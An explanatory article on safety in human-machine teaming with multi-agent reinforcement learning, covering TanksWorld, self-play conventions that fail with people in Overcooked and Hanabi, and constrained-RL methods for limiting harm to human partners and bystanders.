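# Human-machine teaming as a safety problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning

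## What human-machine teaming is and why it raises safety problems

In human-machine teaming, one or more people and one or more machine agents share a task, and their actions jointly decide whether it succeeds. The machine may be a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) surveys uses in defence, healthcare, robotics and industry. Some of these machines learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training several agents this way in one environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. The safety problem arises because an agent may train only with other programs as teammates before it is deployed with a person.

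Suppose a person and a robot arm pack orders at the same bench. Every order needs one part from the left bin and one from the right, and the bins are so close together that the person's hand and the robot's gripper can collide.

### Teammate, tool, supervised machine

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter written by an expert committee with military operations in mind, adopts a definition under which people and AI systems that work side by side are a team only if they need to collaborate and coordinate to complete the task. The committee builds on older research on human teams, which requires common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence is the most important of these criteria. A soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but both are tools because neither has its own role or any share in understanding the mission. The committee also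 excludes some groups of people by the same test, such as individuals who each report to a superior and receive separate orders.

Teaming also differs from supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, watches whether operations run normally, and intervenes when they do not. For example, a person might watch from a console while an arm repeats a programmed motion. The arm at the packing bench becomes a teammate when it chooses a bin while the person is also choosing one, because the best choice for each then depends on what the other chooses.

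Researchers define human-machine teaming differently. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese lists the criteria used in a review of 76 empirical studies: at least two members working interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency. Chen and colleagues use "human-machine teaming" for low to medium machine autonomy and "human-autonomy teaming" for high autonomy. Both definitions include some form of interdependence, which matters more here than the labels.

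Ben Shneiderman argues that calling a machine a "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver and may deceive users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves the person's goals. The National Academies committee considers his objection and concedes that current systems fall well short of good teammates. It keeps the metaphor because it directs attention to coordination, and it points out that soldiers have long worked with animals. It also denies that teammates must have equal authority, and reports general agreement in the field that the human should be in charge. That answers part of Shneiderman's objection, but not his concern that the word may deceive users.

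Designers of artificial team players commonly ask three things of them:

- Observability: the machine makes its status, knowledge and intentions available to the others. A lamp lights over the bin that the arm is about to enter.
- Predictability: the others can rely on its behaviour when they plan their own. The arm does not switch bins halfway through a reach.
- Directability: teammates can steer it, and it can steer them. The person can send the arm to the other bin, and the arm can signal the person to hold back.

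The National Academies committee judges that a human-AI team will not outperform people or machines working alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and exert control over it in time. This is expert opinion, not an experimental finding. According to the team research, a team's performance is also not the sum of its members' separate performances, so a perfect safety record for the arm on its own is weak evidence that the arm and the person will be safe together.

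### How an agent learns to share a bench

The standard model of several agents acting in one environment is the Markov game. For the bench, it consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Each state records where the hand, the gripper and the parts are. At every step, the robot and the person each reach left, reach right or wait, and each receives a reward. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a_R, a_H) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the present state is s, the robot does a_R and the person does a_H.

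A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Rewards over an episode add up to the return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the robot's policy to raise the return it can expect.

From the robot's side, the person is part of the environment. Given only the robot's own action, the chance of the next state is

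P(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) · P(s′ | s, a_R, a_H),

with the sum running over everything the person might do. A different person means a different π_H, and the left-hand side changes although the bench, the bins and the arm are exactly as before. So a robot that learned its job with one partner and then meets another has, in a quite literal sense, moved to a new environment.

Cooperative tasks usually give every team member the same reward. In a simple example without humans, from *Learning multi-agent cooperation* (Rivera, Staley and Llorens, 2022), three agents must cover three targets. The team earns 1 for each occupied target at each of 300 steps, so the maximum score is 900. Agents trained with a common critic, a component that evaluates their joint behaviour during training and is removed afterwards, averaged more than 800. Scores stayed low under two simpler arrangements. The researchers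 attribute the difference to credit assignment, the difficulty of telling whose action earned a shared reward. The environment did not penalise collisions, so a near-perfect score does not show how often the agents ran into one another.

Suppose the robot and the person at the bench share a reward of 1 for each step in which they reach into different bins, and 0 otherwise. In self-play, the robot trains with a copy of itself in the person's place. If the robot settles on the left bin and the copy on the right, they earn an undiscounted return of 10 over ten steps. If a person then replaces the copy and reaches right seven times and left three times, the return falls to 7, and the person's hand and the robot's gripper collide three times. The return is also 7 if the person reaches right seven times and waits for the other three steps, but nobody gets hurt, so we can't distinguish the two cases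 by return alone.

Behaviour cloning is one way to build a more human-like partner for a machine. Researchers record what people observed and what they did next, then use supervised learning to fit a policy that gives high probability to the recorded actions. The policy can then serve as a human proxy, standing in for a person during training or testing. It reproduces what people did in the recorded sessions, but the recordings do not include their reasons.

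### Three meanings of safety

"Safe" can mean at least three things at that bench, and a system can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Harm to the human partner is the most obvious kind, such as when the gripper strikes their hand. Harm to bystanders affects people or property outside the team, such as when the arm swings into a colleague walking past. Failure of the joint task means that the order goes out wrong. This is hardly a safety problem when the order is a parcel of socks, but in a hospital pharmacy it may be the worst of the three.

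A robot arm that never moves harms neither its human partner nor bystanders, but it always fails the task. An arm that works as fast as possible may complete the task but harm people in the process. A claim that a team is "safe" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether it is based on harm to the partner, harm to bystanders, or task failure.

### TanksWorld

In February 2020, Rivera, Lyons and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proposed *TanksWorld*, a simulated environment in which all three could go wrong at once. They considered existing safety environments either too simple or too narrow. The best-known collection, AI Safety Gridworlds, puts a single AI-controlled entity in each small puzzle, so it has no teammates. Driving simulators involve people but tend to be used to assess safety one car at a time.

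TanksWorld is a battle between two teams of tanks in a closed arena with trees, rocks and buildings. Team size is adjustable, and the later experiments used five against five. Neutral tanks wander through the scene at random, and either side can hit them by mistake. Each tank can drive, turn and fire.

Each tank sees only part of the map. Its input is an image of 128 by 128 pixels in four layers (allies, visible enemies, neutral tanks, obstacles), drawn relative to its own position and heading. An enemy appears in the image if it is within a set radius of the tank or of an ally within communication range, and allies relay sightings in a chain. Tanks that spread out cover more ground but may lose contact with one another. Researchers can shorten the communication range to simulate unreliable radio.

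Researchers can represent human teammates by replacing some allied policies with proxies of varying skill, either cloned from human demonstrations or written by hand as explicit models of behaviour. Rivera and colleagues describe an input that gives the position and heading of each ally but does not mark which allies are human proxies, so an agent would have to infer this from how the tanks move.

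The environment returns separate counts of allies, neutral tanks and opponents destroyed, and the researcher decides how to weigh them. The neutral count corresponds to harm to bystanders, and the opponent count to progress on the task. The allied count only partly captures harm to the human partner, because it doesn't distinguish lost proxies from lost machines.

### Why people make it harder

The paper's argument about people is only a few sentences long, and no experiment in the paper supports it. It is still worth explaining because it involves four difficulties that are easy to confuse.

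Even people who are very good at a task may pass up near-term reward, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because they are pursuing an objective that the agent cannot observe. Suppose the person at the bench leaves the nearest part where it is. She may have misjudged the distance, or she may have seen a crack in the part. The robot observes the same motion either way, but it should fetch the part for her in the first case and leave it alone in the second. Machine teammates can also have hidden objectives, but developers can usually inspect a machine's reward function or retrain its policy, which they cannot do with a person.

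An agent must adapt to an unpredictable partner, which Rivera and colleagues note is particularly hard where exploration must be safe. A reinforcement learning agent learns what works by trying things, so the arm must at some point enter a person's half of the bench to learn how she reacts. In simulation, the arm can make a thousand bad reaches without hurting anyone, but with a real person each one risks injury.

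People must also learn to predict the machine accurately, and they keep learning after its training has ended. Research on all-machine teams can assume more convenient partners. *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) separates risk caused by teammates from risk caused by the environment, which lets an agent be optimistic about teammates because they "can prosocially adapt". The paper reports strong results in StarCraft battles. At the bench, the same optimism would mean betting that the person will pull her hand back in time. She may well do so in her second month, but on her first morning she has no idea what the arm is about to do.

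Harm to bystanders is also harder to avoid when the human partner's choices are hard to model. If the partner unexpectedly swings a carton across the bench, the robot's arm has to move elsewhere, possibly into the walkway. To avoid a passer-by, the robot has to predict what both people will do, and an error in one prediction makes the other unreliable.

Teams of learned agents can be unsafe even when no people are involved. *MAMPS* (2019) reports navigation experiments with MADDPG, an established multi-agent learning algorithm, using a reward that included a penalty for collisions. With four agents and four obstacles, fewer than half of the agents stayed safe for a whole episode. Human-machine teams merit separate study because people add difficulties to a problem that exists without them, and because the usual remedy, more joint training, is slow and risky when a person taking part could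 be injured.

There is also a gap between this argument and the environment built to study it. Rivera and colleagues distinguish known unknowns, which a designer can represent in a model, from unknown unknowns, which training does not adequately represent. A teammate of variable skill, cloned from recorded demonstrations, is mostly a known unknown. A person who behaves unlike any of those demonstrations is the harder case, and a policy fitted to them is unlikely to reproduce that behavior.

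### What came after the proposal

The 2020 paper was presented as a work in progress, without baseline results. Those were to come later, along with reference code and a competition for outside researchers once the rules were stable.

In *The AI Arena*, Staley, Rivera and Llorens (2021) presented a software framework for training many agents at once. They included TanksWorld as a demonstration and gave public web addresses for both. The next year, the same three researchers published a journal article on a TanksWorld experiment that tested when to start penalizing harm. One team trained against static, random, passive and aggressive opponents. In one condition, the penalty for damaging or killing an ally or a neutral tank was 0.3 from the start. In the other, it rose from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05 over four million training steps. The team plateaued just below zero with the fixed penalty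 and ended higher with the gradual one. Rivera and colleagues (2022) explain that early penalties discouraged exploration, so the team settled into a poor policy.

This is a real finding about training, but it has little bearing on the 2020 argument. All five teammates used and trained a single policy, which is self-play within the team. The experiment included no people or human proxies. It also measured only a single combined reward, so a higher curve could come from fewer dead bystanders, more dead enemies, or both. The 2021 preprint described an environment that challenges agents to cooperate with diverse teammates "including humans". The journal version drops those two words, which fits the change of subject.

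Neither publication reports the planned competition. A different competition was held at a 2024 conference on autonomous agents. Teams played maritime capture the flag, and the best entries went on to control real unmanned boats. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* describes a trade-off between winning and safety among the entries, the same trade-off TanksWorld was meant to expose.

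Other researchers have since tested artificial partners with real people. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), participants worked with an artificial partner to herd three to five moving targets into a containment zone as quickly as possible. The experimenters did not tell them which policy controlled the partner. Each participant practised alone, then played 24 trials with the partner. The researchers excluded the first six from the analysis to give participants time to get used to it. This is sensible for comparing skill, but those six trials may be the most relevant to safety, because that is when people know least about what the machine will do.

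## Diagnosing why agents trained together fail with people

By 2019, agents trained mainly against other agents, often copies of themselves, were beating strong human players at Go, Dota and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that the same method would not produce good teammates for people. Their reason has more to do with a game's payoff structure than with people.

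### Mistakes in competitive and cooperative games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write J(π, σ) for the return the agent can expect when it follows policy π and the other player follows σ. A competitive agent looks for the policy π* with the best worst case. If that worst case is v, then

J(π*, σ) ≥ v for every σ.

An agent playing π* earns v against a perfect opponent and at least v against one who makes mistakes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game tree in which the agent takes a branch worth 3 against best play, but collects 7 because the human opponent errs. An agent that has actually found π* therefore loses nothing by playing people for the first time in the final match, however strangely they play.

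With a shared reward, the inequality points the other way. Self-play searches for the pair of policies (π₁*, π₂*) with the highest joint return, and if it finds that pair, then

J(π₁*, σ) ≤ J(π₁*, π₂*) for every σ.

A partner who departs from π₂* can at best match the expected return, and there is no guaranteed limit on how far the return can fall below it. In the cooperative version of the tree, the agent heads for a branch worth 8, the person makes the wrong move, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

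*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes another difference between two-player zero-sum games and cooperative ones. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can use strategies from different equilibria without either doing worse. In a cooperative game those strategies may not work together, so an excellent strategy is of little use unless the partner has the matching one.

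Some evidence points the other way, since mixed teams of people and machines did well in Dota and in a video-game version of capture the flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the machines' individual skill may explain those results better than coordination does. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

The packing bench shows how much a partner's mistakes matter for safety. The arm can hold a carton open while the person drops in both parts, or it can pack the order alone. Take some invented payoffs, of which the 8 and the 1 match the tree above. The joint plan pays 8 if the person does her part and 1 if she doesn't. Packing alone pays 3 whatever she does. If p is the chance that she fails to do her part, the joint plan is worth

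8(1 − p) + 1·p = 8 − 7p,

which beats 3 as long as p is below 5/7. The arm should join in even with a partner who fails more often than she succeeds.

If the failed plan also injures her, and the injury subtracts 43 on the same scale, failure has a value of 1 − 43 = −42. The joint plan's expected value is then 8 − 50p, so acting alone is better when p exceeds 1/10. If the injury subtracts c, the threshold is 5/(7 + c).

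If a person slips one time in five and the arm's reward omits the injury, the arm values the joint plan at 6.6 and chooses it. Counting the injury lowers the plan's value to −2. Self-play does little to reveal this difference, because a copy of the arm almost always does its part, and this keeps the partner's failure rate p close to zero throughout training.

### Conventions that no person would guess

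The arm and the person in that example at least agree on the joint plan. Many tasks have several equally good plans, so the team needs a convention, a way to coordinate that works only if everyone follows it, such as driving on the left. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Self-play settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time, even though each never crashed with its own training partner.

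Self-play can even lead agents to the plans that are hardest to coordinate on with a new partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because their reward is higher. Two agents trained separately then match with probability 1/9, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have earned 0.9 every time.

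The card game Hanabi produces much stranger conventions. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's hand but not her own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all of her partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrong plays end the game. Bard and colleagues calculate that a pair can give at most 29 hints, too few to state the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore have to make each hint convey more than the colour or number it names.

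Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pair of agents that averaged 24.17 points. They found that the agents used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", and the partner did so on its next turn in more than 80% of cases. This code is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents conveyed roughly 40% of their information through conventions like this one rather than through the literal content of hints and card counting.

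A person who hears "red" learns which of her cards are red and has no reason to play her newest card. If she says "red" to mark a card worth keeping, the agent will probably play its newest card, which may cost the team a life. The agents also sometimes tried to play an unplayable card purely as a message, which would look like a blunder to a human partner.

People have conventions in Hanabi too, but they base them on guesses about intent. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners play a card they can only partly identify, because they reason that their partner probably wouldn't have mentioned it otherwise.

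Cross-play tests how well agents' conventions work with new partners by pairing agents that were trained separately. Bard and colleagues took the ten best of 50 two-player agents from independent training runs, added one agent of a different design, and ran 1,000 games for each pairing. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but only slightly more than zero with one another. The scoring rule exaggerates the drop, because a team that loses its third life gets zero regardless of how many cards it has already played. But the conventions did conflict. One agent used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

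*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a toy version of Hanabi. The runs settled on different conventions, and agents from different runs miscoordinated when paired, so the complexity of the full game is not the cause of the failure.

Good cross-play scores can also mislead. Hu and colleagues tested a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 points when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed. In games with 20 members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended because the team had lost all its lives. Agents designed and trained the same way may well share a convention that no person knows. One of the designs that Bard and colleagues tested learned nearly identical strategies in every run, so cross-play among those agents would not have revealed a problem.

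Later training methods have improved on these scores and narrowed the gap. Hu and colleagues raised average cross-play from 2.52 to 22.07 points, and the agent in Kantack (2021), *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, averaged 16.5 with 21 people it had never played with.

### The Overcooked experiment

Hanabi centers on hidden information. To test their argument in a game where both players see everything and still have to coordinate, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of it.

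The researchers designed five kitchens and recorded pairs of people playing in each, about 16 recordings per kitchen.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Human-human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a small space | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook's position suits a different job | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get around a loop without blocking each other | 16 |
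| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it | 15 |

The table excludes recordings that stopped early or scored below roughly what one person could score alone. The researchers split each kitchen's remaining recordings at random into two groups and used behaviour cloning to fit a policy to each. One clone was available for training agents, and the other served as the human proxy in tests. This ensured that no agent, apart from a deliberate benchmark, trained with the partner used to test it.

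The clones were simple. When paired with copies of themselves, most performed about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but they did much worse in the last two. They also sometimes got stuck, such as by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action.

They compared these agents:

- a self-play agent;
- a population agent, trained in a group of three in which a modified copy of the best periodically replaced the worst;
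- a joint planner, which computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carries out its own first step, and plans again after seeing what the partner did;
- the training clone itself, used directly as a teammate;
- a clone-trained agent, which began in self-play and gradually switched to the training clone as its partner;
- a planner that used the training clone to predict its partner.

As a benchmark, they also trained an agent with the test proxy itself. That agent's score approximates the best any agent could achieve with the proxy.

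The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even the clone, which had learned only to imitate. The agent trained with the clone beat both and came closer to the benchmark. Each score was the average reward over 400 time steps, across 100 games and five training runs.

The benchmark helps because a low score with a person does not by itself show that the agent is at fault. The person may simply be slow. If S is the self-play agent, H the human proxy and B the benchmark agent, the drop splits into two parts:

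J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(B, H)] + [J(B, H) − J(S, H)].

The first bracket is the loss due to an imperfect partner, which better training of the agent cannot recover. The second is the loss due to the agent itself. Carroll and colleagues found that the second loss was substantial, so human clumsiness alone does not explain the result. The split is approximate because the benchmark is itself a trained agent and may fall short of the true best response.

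Planning was computationally feasible in only two kitchens. In those, the joint planner paired with itself outscored the learned agents paired with themselves, but it fell far below the benchmark when paired with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the planner assumed the fastest possible movements and human play is much slower. Giving the planner an exact model of its partner restored much of the score. Using the training clone as a model of the proxy did not, and the pair often got stuck in a loop until the end of the game, with little or no reward. An agent that treats its model of a partner as exact can do very badly even when the model is nearly right.

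### Real people at the keyboard

In the human test, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with either a self-play, a population or a clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people had scored together. Across all five, the type of agent had a significant effect on reward, F(2, 224) = 6.49, and people scored significantly more with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population agent (p < .01).

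The pattern was the same as in simulation but weaker, and it depends partly on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games before the analysis. Some were broken or incomplete, and in many others the person was watching the agent or getting in its way, perhaps to see where it would break, instead of trying to cook. With those games restored, the advantage over the self-play agent just misses significance (p = .06), while the advantage over the population agent remains. The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect in this second analysis, but its F value, 4.10 on 2 and 250 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p value of about .018.

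The excluded games matter for safety because a physical robot might do harm when working with people who test a new machine and block its path. The filter on the original recordings also kept the weakest pairs out of the clones' training data.

Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap shrank because real people learn during the game, and the proxy cannot. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with a person standing in the way. The team's score recovered because people worked this out and moved. In Coordination Ring, those agents usually stuck to one direction of travel and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Collisions in this game only waste time, and the researchers did not report them separately. If the agent were a robot arm that could injure someone, a score that recovered this way would be poor evidence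 of safety.

### Telling the causes apart

Carroll and colleagues (2019) attribute the failure to agents assuming that their partners are either optimal or like themselves. They also consider whether training with a clone helped because it exposed the agent to more variety, not because the clone resembled people. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with one visits a wider range of states. They think this explanation is unlikely because the population agent should also have seen more variety and still did badly. The planner's score also fell, even though a planner can compute a move in any state.

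Later evidence favours the rival explanation, at least for the learned agents. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to training the kinds of states an agent might encounter with an unknown partner. They conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked are largely due to poor coverage of states rather than a deeper difficulty of coordination. They therefore judge the original game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without practising together, and they built new kitchens in which covering every state is not enough. The population of three similar agents used in 2019 was probably too narrow to rule out poor coverage. Missing states explain the planner's failure less well than its assumption of fast, faultless movement does.

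So a poor score with a person has at least three possible causes, and they call for different repairs. A designer can look for these signs:

- Convention mismatch: failures begin in ordinary situations that came up constantly in training, and the same signal draws the same wrong response every time. The agent does well with its own copy and badly with skilled partners trained elsewhere. Hu and colleagues tabulated how often each action followed each action by the partner. Two agents with very different tables are likely to misread each other.
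- Wrong assumption of human optimality: the agent and the person are following the same plan, but the agent acts as if she had already finished her part. It waits beside an empty pot, or starts a movement that is safe only if she moves first. Results get worse as she slows down or makes more slips.
- Unfamiliar states: the agent freezes, repeats itself or acts erratically, and the training logs contain few situations like this one. It does no better when its partner is a copy of itself. Repetition alone proves little, since the planners in Overcooked also looped when their model of the partner was wrong.

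One measurement can show that something is wrong before anyone looks for the cause. Take a recording of T steps in which a person played, put the agent's own policy π in her seat, and compute

−(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is what she did in state sₜ. A high value means that she often did things to which the agent's policy gives little probability. Carroll and colleagues found that the self-play and population agents predicted people poorly by this measure, while the clones did reasonably well. The number does not distinguish an odd convention from a slow partner.

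Changing the partner does more to separate the possible causes. In simulation, the designer can restart the game shortly before a failure with a copy of the agent in the person's place. The copy shares the agent's conventions and acts without delay, so if the pair still fails, the state is the likely problem. If they recover, the designer can slow the copy down or make it skip some moves. A drop in performance much larger than a well-adapted partner would suffer from the delay suggests that the agent relies on perfect timing. If the agent copes with the delay, the designer can test its conventions by pairing it with a skilled partner from a separate training run. None of these studies ran the whole sequence. A slowed copy will eventually lead the agent into unfamiliar states, so the first few steps after each restart are the most informative.

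The causes can also trigger one another. Bard and colleagues paired their learned Hanabi agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that infers hidden information by assuming that its partner follows the same rules it does. The learned agents made moves that broke those rules, and SmartBot crashed in every game. Someone who examined only the crash would see a state SmartBot could not handle and might add that state to its tests. Simple fixes of this sort stopped the crashes, but the team still scored zero because the two programs followed different conventions.

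## Writing down the safety requirements

At the packing bench, whether the arm should join a shared plan or work alone depended on whether its reward counted injuries. Before training starts, a designer therefore has to decide how to account for harm. The simplest option is to subtract harm from the task reward and train on the result.

### Why one score is not enough

Rivera and colleagues give an example scoring scheme for TanksWorld. A tank gains 1 point for each enemy it destroys. It loses 1 point for each ally or neutral tank it destroys, and 1 point if it dies. In a five-a-side battle with two neutral tanks, the best possible score is 5. The worst is −7, for a tank that destroys both neutral tanks and all four allies before dying.

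A tank that destroys all five enemies, one neutral tank and one ally scores 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. A tank that destroys three enemies and no other tanks also scores 3, so training on this score does not favor the second outcome over the first.

Raising the penalty breaks the tie, but with a penalty of w, destroying a neutral tank still raises the score if it leads to more than w extra enemy losses. A penalty of 6 is more than the agent could gain by destroying all five enemies. However, training maximises the expected score, and a one in ten chance of hitting a neutral tank lowers that by only 0.6. The agent should therefore still take a shot with that risk if it is sure to destroy an enemy.

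*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) points out that each set of penalty weights has its own optimal solution, so whoever picks the weights also picks how much harm to accept, usually without stating it. A fixed weight penalizes damage to the tenth building as much as damage to the first, so it can't express the preference Rivera and colleagues describe, in which some property damage may be tolerable, less is better, and more is unacceptable beyond some point.

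### Limits and the Lagrangian method

A constrained Markov game adds a safety cost and a limit to the ordinary Markov game. The safety cost is a count or measure of harm, recorded separately from task reward. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected task return, J_C is the expected safety cost of an episode, and d is the limit. In TanksWorld, a designer could maximise enemy losses while keeping expected neutral losses below 0.1 per battle and expected allied losses below 0.5, with a separate constraint for each.

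How a safety requirement counts harm matters as much as the limit it sets. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) averages the cost over all agents at each step. If one of five teammates is a person and every collision hits her, the average is only a fifth of the harm she suffers. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) counts only the worst moment of an episode, so a second, equally hard collision adds nothing. Either way of counting is defensible for a team of robots, but a human teammate should have her own count and her own limit.

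The usual way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty but adjusts the weight during training. It works with the expression

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and proceeds as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record reward and safety cost separately.
2. Estimate how much more reward (A_R) and how much more cost (A_C) each action led to than expected. Adjust the policy so that actions with a high A_R − λA_C become more likely.
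3. Compare the batch's average cost Ĉ with the limit, and set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat with the new policy and the new weight.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) describe λ as a price. It rises while the team exceeds its safety budget, falls while the team is under budget, and never goes below zero.

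Suppose that with one particular partner, the arm can pack 100 orders a shift at a fast setting, with 0.10 expected collisions, or 80 orders at a careful setting, with 0.02. The limit is 0.05. The fast setting is better as long as 100 − 0.10λ exceeds 80 − 0.02λ, which means λ below 250. If λ starts at 0 and η is 1,000, each fast shift adds 50 to it. After five shifts λ reaches 250 and the settings tie. Beyond that the arm switches to careful, and each careful shift takes 30 off. From then on λ hovers around 250, and the arm works fast on about three shifts in eight:

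(3/8 × 0.10) + (5/8 × 0.02) = 0.05.

The average sits exactly on the limit, even though every fast shift carries twice the permitted risk. This is how the method works in general. Each update changes λ by at least η(Ĉ − d), so after K updates

average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK).

If λ stops growing, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a bound of this kind for their own method and note that it does not limit the number of episodes that break the rule. Li and Azizan (2024) similarly object, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, that the whole approach of limiting cumulative cost does not ensure safety at all times.

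Giving the safety cost too much weight can stop agents from doing their task. Shmueli and Shperberg tested fixed weights in a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight. The cost counted the team's lost units and, if any enemies were left at the end, generally its surviving units too. With a weight of 0, the team won 63% of battles at an average cost of 5.28. With a weight of 1, it won 97% at an average cost of 1.75. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. If the cost had counted only lost units, avoiding combat might have appeared very safe.

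The method also assumes that the best penalty weight leads to the best policy allowed by the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that no value is lost this way for a single agent with a sufficiently general class of policies. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) shows that the result fails for cooperative teams, because their members choose actions independently. At the bench, "arm left, hand right" and "arm right, hand left" are both safe, but if the arm and the person each toss their own coin to choose a plan, they collide half the time. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) recovers the guarantee under different assumptions, including a set of joint policies in which any mixture of two policies is also in the set. If only the arm is learning and the person's policy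 stays fixed, she is part of its environment, and the single-agent result should apply.

### What the human partner changes

Different people follow different policies. The expected cost J_C(π, π_H) depends on the person's policy π_H as well as the arm's policy π, so a limit that holds with the training partners may fail with someone new. A requirement such as "expected cost below 0.05" is incomplete unless it specifies which people the arm will work with.

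Suppose the chance of a collision during a shift is 0.01 for nine tenths of partners and 0.3 for the remaining tenth, perhaps because they reach across the bench with their left hand. The average is

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.039.

The average risk of 0.039 meets a limit of 0.05, but the one partner in ten who reaches across faces a risk of 0.30, six times the limit. If a share q of partners reach across, the average is 0.01 + 0.29q, which exceeds 0.05 once q passes about 14%. A warehouse that hired a few more left-handed packers would therefore break the limit without any change to the arm.

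Simulated partners can hide this. Shmueli and Shperberg trained their agents inside a learned simulator and compared its predicted costs with real ones, though their "real" system was itself a game or a simulated robot. The simulator underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings for which they give percentages. They therefore set the penalty from measured cost. A human proxy is also a learned model, so a penalty set only with proxies could be too low for people.

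A designer can apply the limit to different groups of partners:

- Average limit: Σ p_k · J_C(π, σ_k) ≤ d, where p_k is the share of partners who behave according to policy σ_k.
- Worst-tenth limit: the average cost among the most exposed tenth of partners must stay below d.
- Every-partner limit: J_C(π, σ_k) ≤ d for each k.

An average limit needs only a representative sample of partners and a single penalty weight. The exposed tenth bear the price of that convenience.

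A worst-tenth limit would catch the problem at the bench, because 0.3 is far above 0.05. It would miss the same problem if only one partner in a hundred reached across. The worst tenth would then include nine ordinary people for every exposed one, and its average would again be 0.039. The limit also requires more data, because in a trial with 200 people the estimate for the worst tenth rests on 20 of them.

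An every-partner limit protects each listed type of partner but slows the work. Suppose the careful setting lowers the exposed partners' risk from 0.3 to 0.04 but also cuts output from 100 orders a shift to 80. If the arm cannot tell who is at the bench, it must use the careful setting with everyone and packs 80 orders a shift. If it can reliably recognise exposed partners, who work a tenth of the shifts, it can use the careful setting only with them and averages (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 80) = 98. In this example, 18 of the 20 orders lost per shift are lost because the arm doesn't know who its partner is.

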